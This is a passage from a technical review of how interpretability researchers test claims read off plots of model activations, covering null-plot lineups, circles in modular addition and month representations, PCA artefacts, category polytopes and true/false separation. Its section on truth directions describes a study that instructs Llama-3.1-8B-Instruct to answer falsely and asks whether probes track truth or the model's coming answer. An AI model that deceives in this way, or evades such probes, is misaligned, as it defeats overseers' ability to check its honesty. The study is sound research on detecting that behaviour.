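One of their examples resembles a projection of activations. It uses 3,571 gene measurements from each of 72 leukaemia patients and a method that searches for the two-dimensional view in which the types of leukaemia are furthest apart. For each null plot, they shuffled the patients' diagnoses and ran the search again. Repeating the search is essential because, with so many more measurements than patients, it can find some separation for almost any labels. Similarly, if a researcher has 300 activations of 768 numbers each,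 a flat boundary can almost always divide them perfectly, however they are labelled. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) mentions a published study in which researchers overinterpreted a projection of this type, where the separated groups did not differ in gene expression at all.

Li and colleagues advise against a lineup where an adequate conventional test exists, because recruiting viewers takes more work. But in an experiment with plots used to check regression models, they found that conventional tests often reject a model over departures too small to matter. The same could happen in interpretability, where a researcher can easily collect a million activations and almost any difference between two groups will be statistically significant. A lineup would show whether the difference is large enough to see.

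Interpretability researchers have used parts of this procedure. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not tell their annotators which sets were random. This comes close to a lineup, although the annotators judged each set separately instead of picking the odd one out. Cammarata and colleagues also worked blind when they sorted images for a curve neuron, but they had no null model.

A full lineup would be easy to build for several common figures. For a projection coloured by category, each null plot would use shuffled labels. For a feature's top-activating examples, the other 19 panels could show the top examples for random directions, and a viewer would try to pick out the feature's panel. Given Bolukbasi and colleagues' results, a viewer would probably have trouble picking out a BERT neuron this way.

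The null plots must also reproduce the author's selection. If the published heatmap was the most striking of 144, each of the other 19 should be the most striking of 144 heads from a null network. The 20 plots must differ only in their data. Some papers draw the real and null data in different colours, and *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) points out that this adds a visible difference to the plot, so viewers can no longer test whether they would have seen one in the data. A figure with panels headed "trained" and "random" has the same weakness, because the reader knows which panel is supposed to contain the pattern.

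## Circles and curves in plots of model representations

Some projections of model representations show the days of the week or the months in a ring, in the correct order. This rarely happens by chance, since seven points can go round a ring in 360 orders and twelve points in about 20 million. The ring also suggests a stronger claim, that the model answers "what is five months after November?" by moving around it. Researchers first tested a claim of this kind in small networks trained only on arithmetic.

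### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps round, as hours do on a clock, so with a modulus of 12, 10 + 5 = 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs. The model eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

The network had learned to represent each number a by waves of the form

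(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/113

For each whole number k, the 113 points lie on a circle, and k sets how far around the circle each step of 1 moves. The later parts of this network relied on five values of k, so the network had five circles.

Nanda and colleagues proposed that the network adds the angles of the two inputs, using the identity

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

and the matching one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos w(a+b−c), which is highest when c is correct. With a single circle, some wrong answers would score almost as well. Adding the scores from five circles separates them, because only the correct answer is at the peak of all five waves.

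Many algorithms could use circular embeddings, so the researchers also measured the later steps. A sum of the five predicted waves explained 95 per cent of the variance in the output scores. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the already tiny loss by 70 per cent.

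The clearest result concerns ten directions in the MLP's output, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When the researchers kept only these directions, the loss halved. When they removed them, it rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing. The tests supported the claim that this network uses its circles. They gave weaker evidence about how it combines the two inputs, and a competing explanation of that step soon appeared.

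### Two algorithms for one circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. One had standard attention and the other had constant attention, which weights all inputs equally. Both learned circular embeddings, but the researchers concluded that the two networks used them differently.

They called the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described the *clock*. It multiplies coordinates in order to add angles, and the result always lies on the circle, at a distance of 1 from the centre. The alternative, the *pizza*, adds the two points themselves:

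(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The right-hand side is a point at angle w(a+b)/2, multiplied by a length that depends on the difference between a and b. With a modulus of 12 and w = 2π/12, the inputs 3 and 9 are on opposite sides of the circle. Their difference is 6, so the length is 2 cos(π/2) = 0 and the points cancel. The points for 2 and 8 also cancel, so the network gets the same information for two sums with different answers, 0 and 10. The clock avoids this problem because it adds the angles 90° and 270° to get 360°, the position of 0.

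Because the angle is halved, two sums that are equal modulo 12 can land on opposite sides of the centre. For example, 1 + 2 and 7 + 8 both equal 3 modulo 12, but their combined points lie at 45° and 225°. A network using the pizza must therefore treat opposite directions as the same answer. This requires something like an absolute value, which a standard MLP can compute easily, and it makes the region for each answer look like a pair of opposite slices. Multiplication is harder for an MLP, though attention can help with it.

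For the correct answer, the clock's score should be the same for every pair of inputs, whereas the pizza's should be proportional to |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called *distance irrelevance*:

q = (average spread of the correct score among pairs with the same a−b) / (spread of the correct score over all pairs)

Here "spread" is the standard deviation. The value of q is 0 if the score depends only on the difference between the inputs, and close to 1 if the difference doesn't matter.

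*Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly an output score responds to small changes in the two input vectors, using the cosine similarity between the two gradients. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the vectors, so the gradients should be equal and the measure 1. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other, so the gradients generally differ.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Standard attention |
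|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

When the researchers kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall and to zero at particular differences between a and b, as expected if the network uses the pizza algorithm. The other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

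They also isolated one circle at a time and compared how well each formula fitted the constant-attention network's output. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance, and the clock formula explained 75 per cent. An author who had tested only the clock formula might have reported 75 per cent as reasonable support for it.

Not every network that learns the task arranges the numbers in circles. Only 34 per cent of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks, and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones, passed their test for circular embeddings. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The test required the first four principal components to match waves almost perfectly, so some of the networks that failed may have been partly circular.

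### Are the clock and the pizza different?

Two later papers argue that these networks share one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. Each group of neurons with the same frequency favours a set of evenly spaced answers. In the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues released, a neuron with frequency 15 that responded strongly to one number also responded strongly to the numbers four above and four below it, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Groups with other frequencies favour other sets, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups favour. The paper finds the same pattern in a clock network.

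Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied the first layer more closely. They started from earlier evidence that each neuron's input, before the neuron applies its nonlinearity, is approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are constants for that neuron. If the two constants are equal, this becomes

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

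which depends on the inputs only through the sum of their two points. The whole group of neurons then traces out a filled disc, as in the pizza. If the constants vary independently, the group traces out a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The researchers proved that under these conditions the clock's circle cannot occur in this layer.

They then applied PCA to the clock network that Zhong and colleagues released. The first two components accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance in a group of neurons, and the points formed a disc almost identical to the pizza network's. In hundreds of further networks with either kind of attention, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were equal or nearly equal, a sign that φ and ψ match.

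This is good evidence that the two kinds of network are much more alike in their first layer than their names suggest, but weaker evidence that they have the same algorithm. The remaining difference was statistically significant even between the two kinds of attention. The researchers called the networks "nearly the same" because this difference was small, but they had not set a threshold for how small it had to be. Zhong and colleagues' measurements also still need an explanation. One possibility is that standard attention weights change with the inputs, which could make the two gradients unequal even if the neurons afterwards receive something close to a simple sum.

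The claim that there are two separate algorithms is therefore narrower than it was. The networks differ measurably in how their outputs depend on the inputs, but they seem to compute those outputs from the same kind of first-layer representation. Looking only at the circular embeddings would not have revealed either fact.

### Weekdays and months

Language models place some concepts on circles. The best-known examples come from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and colleagues. They grouped features with similar directions in SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. For each group, they rebuilt the activations from those features alone and projected the results with PCA. In some of the plots, weekdays or months formed a ring, and in another, the years of the twentieth century formed a curve.

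A ring in two dimensions might be a combination of two simpler features, so Engels and colleagues tested whether each candidate feature could be split. One test looks for a pair of axes along which the two coordinates are statistically independent. A round, structureless cloud has such axes, because a point's horizontal position doesn't help predict its vertical position. On a circle, the horizontal position narrows the vertical position to at most two values, however the axes are rotated. The other test checks whether the points are a mixture of two features that seldom occur together, in which case many points should lie close to a single line. The day, month and year groups ranked near the top for resisting both kinds of splitting. The ranking also covered the other groups, which gives some protection against selection.

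They then tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They located the circle within the first five principal components of the activations at the weekday token, moved the representation to another day's position on the circle, and checked whether the answer changed to match. It often did, and in some layers the change had nearly as large an effect as replacing the whole activation.

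These results support the claim that the model uses information in the circle about which day or month the prompt mentions, but they don't show that it finds the answer by rotating around the circle. If the intervention changes the represented day from Monday to Friday before the calculation starts, the answer should change whatever method the model uses.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B does the calculation. The model answers 82 per cent of month questions correctly when the offset is no more than a year. The researchers recovered the circle at the input month's token throughout the network. At the prompt's last token, where the model combines the month and the offset, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, but patching showed that information about the answer was already there at layer 18.

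The researchers suspected that the model finds the month six months after August by ordinary addition: August is month 8, 6 + 8 = 14, and 14 means February. To test this, they patched activations between month questions and plain sums, replacing only the few directions that carried the result. When they patched from "6+8=" into a month question, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they patched from "six months after August" into a sum, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. The output matched this prediction in more than 60 per cent of cases and was never a month.

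The patching results also distinguish addition from movement around a twelve-month ring, on which 9 and 21 are the same position, September. When the researchers patched from month questions whose sums were 9 and 21, the model output different numbers, so at layer 18 it had evidently not yet wrapped the sum round. In some cases it never wrapped it correctly. For questions the model answers wrongly, such as "twenty months after October" (where the sum is 30), patching revealed the correct sum in 63 per cent of attempts.

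The model seems to use circles for the addition, but they have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues found them by training probes on plain sums to predict sines and cosines with every period from 1 to 150. A probe trained to produce a circle will tend to produce one, so the evidence comes from comparing periods and from interventions. The probes could reliably recover only a few periods. Changing the signals at those periods shifted the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours as well, although the researchers had to amplify the signals tenfold. They also found 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18, that write to these circles. Disabling these neurons cut accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 per cent.

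The claim that the model represents months on a circle held up, but the claim that it adds months by rotating around that circle failed for Llama-3.1-8B. Other models may work differently. The circle may still be used at the end of the calculation, because it reappears in the later layers, where the model turns 14 into "February". Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model does this.

### Circles from word statistics

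If the model doesn't need the month circle for addition, something else must explain why it has one. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from how often words appear near each other. Suppose that the tendency of two months to occur together depends only on the interval between them, so that January and March are related in the same way as June and August. Let C(d) be the strength of the association between months d apart, counted round the year. For any whole number k,

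Σⱼ C(i−j) cos(2πkj/12) = λₖ cos(2πki/12), where λₖ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

In words, applying the table of associations to a wave returns the same wave, rescaled. The same is true of the sine wave, with the same λₖ. PCA looks for exactly these patterns, so it finds the waves in pairs of equal size. Associations between months weaken with distance, which makes λ₁ the largest, and the first two components are therefore

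√λ₁ · (cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12))

up to a constant. This is a circle with the months in order. The next pair of waves goes round twice a year and bends the circle out of its plane, which is why three-dimensional plots of the months often look like a saddle.

Historical years don't wrap round, so the same approach predicts an open curve for them. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in simple word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. The curve for years in the Wikipedia embeddings departs from the prediction with kinks at the two world wars, probably because so many articles discuss those years.

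They also tested what happens without the direct associations between months. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but in the experiment they edited the table of statistics and set each pair of months to the rate expected by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out of the PCA because of its other meaning.)

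The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach", so these words carry enough information to reconstruct the order of the months. Keeping only the months and ten strongly seasonal words preserved the circle, but replacing the seasonal words with "one" to "seventeen" left the months in no clear order. These tests make the explanation more convincing than the original result alone, because they show which information the circle depended on.

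The word embeddings also serve as a control for claims about computation. They are fixed lists of numbers fitted to word counts, with no layers that could add, yet they contain the month circle. A model trained on text would probably acquire the circle even if it never used the circle for arithmetic. The circle is therefore evidence that the model has learned which months are close together in the year. A claim that the model computes with the circle needs evidence from interventions at the step where the computation happens.

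### Curves produced by PCA

Circles and arches can arise even more cheaply. In *PCA of High Dimensional Random Walks with Comparison to Neural Network Training* (2018), Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein worked out what PCA does to a random walk, a path in which every step goes in a random direction. Their interest was in plots of how a network's weights change during training. For a long walk of n steps in a space with many dimensions, the position along component k at step t is proportional to

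cos(πkt/n)

and that component holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first three therefore hold about 61, 15 and 7 per cent. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a smooth arch, and plotting other pairs gives loops that cross themselves. An author could easily describe the arch as a turning point in training, but nothing in the walk turns.

If the random walk has to end where it began, its first two components become a sine and a cosine of equal size, each with about 30 per cent of the variance, and together they trace a full circle. Every step is still random apart from the requirement to return. The circle appears because neighbouring points are close together and the sequence closes.

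Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), which is mainly about brain recordings, generalised the warning. It showed that PCA tends to produce waves from any smooth data, and from data in which the same pattern appears at shifted times or places, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Ordinary cross-validation does not expose the problem. It checks whether components found in one part of the data also describe another part, and they do, because both parts are smooth.

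Shuffling the order of the points is also too weak a control, because it destroys the similarity between neighbours. A better null model is a set of random paths that keep this similarity and have the same number of points and dimensions. If these paths produce the same arch or circle, the model's plot shows only that neighbours are similar.

A researcher who claims that a sequence wraps round should compare it with open null paths, and should measure the distance between its first and last points in the full space as well as looking at the plot. In an open random walk through the twelve months, the distance from December to January would typically be about 3.3 (√11) times the distance between neighbouring months, whereas in a closed ring the ratio would be close to 1.

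### Rings imposed by a prompt

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context is King*, put this kind of measurement to use. They told language models that the days of the week now came in a scrambled order, such as Wednesday, Monday and so on, and measured whether the representations followed the new order or the real one. For each day, they averaged the activations at the end of many different questions. They then calculated how different each pair of days was and compared these differences with the number of steps between the days on a ring:

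Tᵢⱼ = min(|i−j|, N−|i−j|)

where N is the number of items. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of numbers, a method known as representational similarity analysis. It uses all the dimensions, so it doesn't depend on which components an author chose to plot.

In Gemma-31B, the average score was 0.87 for the imposed order and −0.03 for the real one. As a null model, the researchers shuffled which day went with which average 2,000 times for each scramble. The unshuffled score beat this null for every scramble they tried. Smaller models followed the imposed order less well, and one stayed closer to the real order.

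Shuffling tests whether the days are in the imposed order. It doesn't test whether that order forms a ring, because a line shares many of a ring's short and long distances. If seven items were spaced like points along a straight line, the rank correlation of their distances with the ring template would be 0.62. David and Fomin's own results show how much this matters. In one experiment, they described the order of the days as either a cycle or a line. They also calculated the effective dimension of the points, which is about 1 for a line and at least 2 for a ring:

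| Model | Imposed shape | Score against the ring | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | Cycle | 0.72 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-31B | Line | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-27B | Cycle | 0.71 | 3.8 |
| Qwen-27B | Line | 0.65 | 2.7 |

For Qwen-27B, the ring score alone hardly distinguishes the two shapes. An effective dimension near 4 also means that the "ring" is far from a flat circle, whatever the two-dimensional plot looks like. David and Fomin therefore also measured the ratio of the gap between the last and first items to the gap between typical neighbours. In Gemma-31B, this ratio was 2.09 when the prompt only listed the days and 1.09 when it included a statement that the first day follows the last. Mentioning those two days together without stating that relation left the gap open, at 2.19. In Qwen-27B, including the statement closed the gap only partly, from 1.96 to 1.36.

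Across eight models, the score for the imposed order had a rank correlation of 0.93 with how clean the ring looked in a PCA plot, judged by how rarely its path crossed itself, and 0.83 with how often the models correctly named the next item. The first correlation suggests that the plots were a fair guide to the score. However, larger models tend to do better on all three measures, and David and Fomin acknowledge that the correlations are not independent of this trend. With only eight models, a correlation of 0.83 is also compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.97. Neither correlation shows that a cleaner ring leads to better answers within a single model.

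To test whether the model uses these activations, David and Fomin replaced the activation for one day with the activation for another. In Gemma-31B, the answer then became the day after the substitute, in whichever order the prompt had set, in every case they tested. The substitution replaced the whole activation, so it shows that the model uses the day's identity together with the stated order. As they note, it does not show that the day's position on the ring carries this information.

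A more direct test would move an activation along the curve and change nothing else. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with Llama 3.2 in *The Shape of Beliefs*, using prompts of random numbers drawn around a particular average. As that average went from 300 to 700, the model's activations formed a smooth curve, though PCA might draw one for any gradually changing set of inputs. To shift the model's predictions from an average of 300 to 500, the researchers moved the activations either in a straight line towards those for 700 or along the curve. The straight route produced predictions much too spread out, while the curved route kept them closer to the target. The curve therefore passes through activations that the later computation handles properly. But the curved route also stays near activations the model normally produces, and this alone could explain its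 advantage.

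## Clusters, separating lines and polytopes in plots of concepts

Other well-known plots show concepts as separate groups. In one, the words for mammals, birds and fish cluster near the corners of a triangle. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) used such plots, along with a theory that predicts them, to argue that language models represent categories as polytopes (flat-sided shapes such as triangles and pyramids) and hierarchies as perpendicular directions. Critics soon produced very similar plots from meaningless categories.

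### How a category becomes a vector

To predict the next token, a language model takes the dot product of its final activation with an *unembedding vector* for each token in its vocabulary. A larger dot product makes the token more probable. Gemma-2B, the main model Park and colleagues studied, has about 256,000 of these vectors, each with 2,048 dimensions. Their analysis uses only these vectors, so it doesn't cover the earlier layers.

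Their first step is *whitening*:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) · (γ(y) − E[γ])

where γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, and E[γ] and Cov(γ) are the mean and covariance over the whole vocabulary. Whitening shrinks the directions in which the vocabulary varies a lot and stretches those in which it varies little, until the variance is 1 in every direction. The theory calls for this because concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and the sex of the person it describes, should then be perpendicular. A matching change to the final activations leaves the model's predictions as they were. However, the choice matters a great deal to the result. When the researchers only centred the vectors and did not whiten them, the perpendicular structure disappeared.

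They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category w, a variant of linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds a direction u, of length 1, along which the category's words all have similarly high values. The category's vector is then

ℓ_w = (u · m_w) u

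where m_w is the average whitened vector of its words. The polytope for several categories is the smallest convex shape that contains their vectors, so three categories give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron.

For a parent category p and a child category c, the theory predicts that

ℓ_p · (ℓ_c − ℓ_p) = 0

The idea is that making the model more likely to mention an animal should not change its odds of mentioning a mammal rather than a bird. The vector for "mammal" should therefore equal the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector.

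### What meaningless categories produce

Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line. More generally, k points form a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in k − 1 dimensions, unless they fit in fewer dimensions. A space of 2,048 dimensions can contain a simplex with 2,049 corners, so a few category vectors will almost always form one. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their definition also assigns a polytope to a set such as "dog", "sandwich" and "running".

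The critics reran the published code on five lists of about 100 unrelated things, treating each list as a category, and then on random unembedding vectors instead of a trained model's. They again got triangles and apparent right angles. They pointed out that the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 2,048 the standard deviation is 0.022, so 95 per cent of random pairs are within about 2.5 degrees of a right angle. Whitening also pushes angles towards 90 degrees, because it removes correlations across the vocabulary.

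Even unrelated words gather at a corner. After whitening, a typical word vector has length √d, and the average of n unrelated words has length √(d/n), which is about 4.5 for n = 100. Each word is included in that average, so it also has a value of about 4.5 along the average's direction. Words outside the list have values around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The plot therefore shows a distinct cluster of words that have nothing in common except being on the researcher's list.

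The prediction that a parent's vector ℓ_p is perpendicular to ℓ_c − ℓ_p, where ℓ_c is the child's vector, needs a different explanation. If ℓ_p and ℓ_c were independent random vectors of equal length, the cosine between ℓ_p and ℓ_c − ℓ_p would be about −0.71, not 0. The prediction holds by default because the parent and child share words. Suppose that "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond" have perpendicular vectors of length 1, that the parent's vector is the average of all six, and that the child's is the average of the first three. Then ℓ_p · ℓ_c and ℓ_p · ℓ_p both equal 1/6, so ℓ_p is exactly perpendicular to ℓ_c − ℓ_p. The same would be true for any invented hierarchy in which the child's words are a subset of the parent's.

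### Results that differ from the default

A later version of the paper added controls that address much of this criticism. In the most useful one, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens. This preserves the size of each category and the overlaps between categories, but removes any connection between the vectors and the tokens' meanings.

| Measurement | Shuffled vectors | Gemma-2B |
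|---|---|---|
| Position of words not used to fit the category's vector (1 = at the vector, 0 = no relation) | Near 0 | Near 1 |
| Vectors of sibling categories, such as mammal and bird | Almost perpendicular | Similar |
| Cosine between ℓ_p and ℓ_c − ℓ_p, using all words | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| The same cosine, with a separate random 70% of the words for each category | About −0.2 | Near 0 |

The test with held-out words is the clearest. A random category looks like a cluster only because its own words determined its vector, so new words assigned to it should land near 0. In Gemma, held-out words from most WordNet categories landed near their category's vector, which means that the words in those categories have something in common. The similarity between siblings is also informative, because unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular and the siblings' vectors were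 not.

The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks. The shuffled vectors fail because drawing separate samples breaks the exact overlap between parent and child. For a parent three times the size of its child, random vectors give a cosine of about −0.19. But if a parent's words divide exactly among its children, and each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, then the parent's vector is a weighted average of its children's vectors. With the same weights, ℓ_p · (ℓ_c − ℓ_p) averages exactly zero over the children, whatever the words mean. Any nested groups of similar words should therefore do fairly well on this test. The result is still some evidence, because the values for individual children could have been far from zero, and in Gemma most were close to it.

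An intervention adds less evidence than it appears to. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.1 on average, and changed the log-odds of a reptile word over a mammal word by only −0.06. These changes follow from dot products between the added direction and the word vectors, and the researchers had fitted the direction to the same words, so a direction fitted to invented categories would also greatly raise the log-odds of one category over the other. The change for reptile and mammal words was small on average, but its standard deviation across pairs of words was 1.2, compared with about 1.4 for an arbitrary direction of the same length.

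The critics also used a weak example, a plot of words for joy and sadness from which they concluded that the method made opposites perpendicular. The researchers they criticised replied that the plot did not use an estimated vector for joy. With one, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, ten times the standard deviation for random directions. Another researcher drew categories at random from Gemma's vocabulary and also got triangles, but their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals. The corners' distance from the centre therefore carries some information, although the triangular shape doesn't.

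The claim that categories form polytopes failed as a finding about the model, because almost any set of categories would form them. A narrower version of the claim about hierarchy held up. Related categories have related vectors in the final layer, and the perpendicular pattern appears in the real data but not in shuffled data, though only after whitening. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that the method cannot handle a name that takes several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" as an example of a baseball player.

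Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation for the part that survived. They found that the association between two words falls roughly exponentially with d, the number of steps between them in WordNet:

f(d) = α e^(−βd)

In the fit they show for a small tree of organisms, β is 1.235, so each extra step cuts the association by about 71 per cent. When they built word vectors from this formula alone, the parent–child cosine was close to zero, as in Gemma. Randomly assigned parents gave values well away from zero.

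The formula also predicts something more specific. PCA should separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. Nava and Wyart tested this on many 15-word trees by comparing the k leading directions predicted by the formula with the k leading directions in real vectors:

(1/k) ‖UₖᵀVₖ‖²

where the columns of Uₖ and Vₖ are the two sets of directions. The score is 1 if they span the same space and averages k/15 for random directions. Both simple word embeddings and Gemma 2B scored well above versions with shuffled labels. As with the circle of months, word statistics are enough to produce the geometry, so a plot of it is no evidence that the model uses it.

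### Lines between true and false statements

A plot that appears to separate true statements from false ones attracts attention because it suggests that a lie detector is possible. The best-known examples come from *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark collected activations from LLaMA-2 models as the models processed simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". True and false statements formed separate groups in PCA plots. Marks and Tegmark also found causal evidence for these statements. When they shifted activations along the line between the average activations for true and false statements, the model tended to treat false statements as true, or the reverse.

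It is less clear how far this picture generalises. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to label statements "True" or "False" and recorded its activations just before it answered. In PCA plots of the activations for 1,496 statements about cities, all built on the same template, true and false statements began to separate at layer 8 and stayed apart to the last layer, 32. But they were mixed together in the plots for two more varied collections, CommonClaim, which contains claims written by an earlier language model, and CounterFact, which contains statements about people, places and religions.

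Long and colleagues trained linear probes on the template statements and their negations, and these probes could still partly separate true from false statements in the varied collections. The mixing in the plots therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information. PCA can miss a difference like this if other properties vary more. Suppose that true and false statements average +2 and −2 along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A threshold at 0 classifies 98 per cent of them correctly, and the variance along this direction is 5. If topic and sentence length each produce a variance of 10 along other directions, a two-dimensional PCA plot shows topic and length, and the groups overlap completely. When every sentence follows one template, little else varies, so truth can account for most of the variation in the plot.

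The model was also less accurate on the varied statements. With a neutral prompt, it correctly labelled about 97 per cent of simple template statements, but only 75 per cent of those in CounterFact and 76 per cent of those in CommonClaim. Some of the overlap may therefore come from statements that the model can't reliably label as true or false.

It is also uncertain whether the separation represents a statement's truth or the model's coming answer, because the activations come from the last position before the model outputs "True" or "False". Long and colleagues repeated the test after instructing the model to answer incorrectly. The model's accuracy on the simple template statements dropped to 10 per cent, but the plot for cities still showed distinct groups. If nearly every answer is reversed, a plot that separates statements by truth also separates them by the coming answer, with the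 colours swapped. A researcher could distinguish the two by fitting a probe under honest instructions and applying it unchanged under deceptive ones. The probe's labels should stay the same if it detects truth and reverse if it detects the coming answer.

The claim that a visible line separates true statements from false ones now covers only short statements that share a template. The broader claim that some direction carries information about truth has better support, but that support comes from probes and interventions rather than plots.

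### Features that fire together

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, stated a null hypothesis for their plot and tested it. They asked whether SAE features that tend to be active in the same passages also have similar directions. Using an SAE with about 16,000 features from the middle of Gemma-2-2b, they recorded which features were active in each block of 256 tokens across 50,000 documents. They grouped features that were often active in the same blocks, without using the features' directions.

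Several measures of co-occurrence are possible. The one that matched the geometry best was the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁· n₀· n·₁ n·₀)

where n₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, n₁₀ the number with only the first active, and so on. The terms with dots are totals, so n₁· counts all blocks in which the first feature is active.

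Li and colleagues plotted the directions with t-SNE, a projection designed to keep neighbouring points together, though it can distort longer distances. Features for code and mathematics occupied one region of the plot, and features for English text occupied another. They called these regions "lobes", by a playful analogy with the brain.

Their null hypothesis was that features active together are scattered evenly in all directions. For one test, they grouped the features a second time, by the cosine similarity of their directions, and measured how well the two groupings agreed using adjusted mutual information, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The score was 954 standard deviations above the scores they got after shuffling the labels of one grouping. For the other test, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction and checked it on the 20 per cent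 of features they had held back. It beat classifiers trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

These tests used the original directions, not the two-dimensional plot, so t-SNE could not have created the result. They supported the claim that features active in the same passages tend to point in similar directions. The huge numbers of standard deviations above chance are weak evidence of how strong that tendency is, because with so many features, the standard deviation under the null is tiny. If two groupings each split 16,000 features in half, an adjusted mutual information of about 0.06, where 1 means the groupings are identical, would be about 950 standard deviations above chance.

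An even scatter is also an easy null hypothesis to reject, because word statistics alone can give related words similar vectors. A stricter control would be a model with trained embeddings and randomised layers, as in the tests of SAE scores. If the lobes were just as distinct in that model, they would not reflect anything the layers had learned. The researcher also chooses how many groups the clustering method returns, so the number of lobes is not a finding. The method separated code and mathematics from English when set to two groups, and mainly split the English features into dialogue and long scientific texts when set to three.

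### Choices that create or hide clusters

The same project shows how much a projection can hide. Li and colleagues also looked for parallelograms, such as one where the step from Austria to Vienna matches the step from Switzerland to Bern. They first searched among SAE features and found mostly noise. In the model's earliest activations, they traced part of the problem to word length, which dominated the leading principal component and separated "Switzerland" from the shorter names. After they used LDA to remove such distractions, the steps from countries to capitals formed a tight cluster, as did those for other relations.

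But a method fitted to separate groups can also create the separation, as in the leukaemia example. A reader who sees tight groups after LDA should therefore check whether the plot includes examples withheld from the fitting. For Gemma's categories, this check distinguished real groups from invented ones.

A meaningless cluster looks more convincing when it has fewer points. In d dimensions, a category of n random words appears √(d/n) standard deviations away from the rest of the vocabulary. With 2,048 dimensions, that distance is 6.4 for 50 words, 2.0 for 500 and 0.6 for 5,000. A group of words with a shared meaning would stay well away from the rest as the category grew, so a published cluster of only a few dozen points can easily be tested by adding more members of the same category.

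Statements written from templates can produce a separating line that works for only one kind of sentence. In a model of truth representations that Long and colleagues adopted from earlier work, one direction, t_G, separates true from false in all statements, and another, t_P, reverses when a statement contains "not". True and false affirmative statements separate along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and equally long, their sum and difference are also perpendicular, so a line that perfectly divides true from false affirmative statements doesn't separate true from false negated ones. This failure can't be seen in a plot of only affirmative statements.

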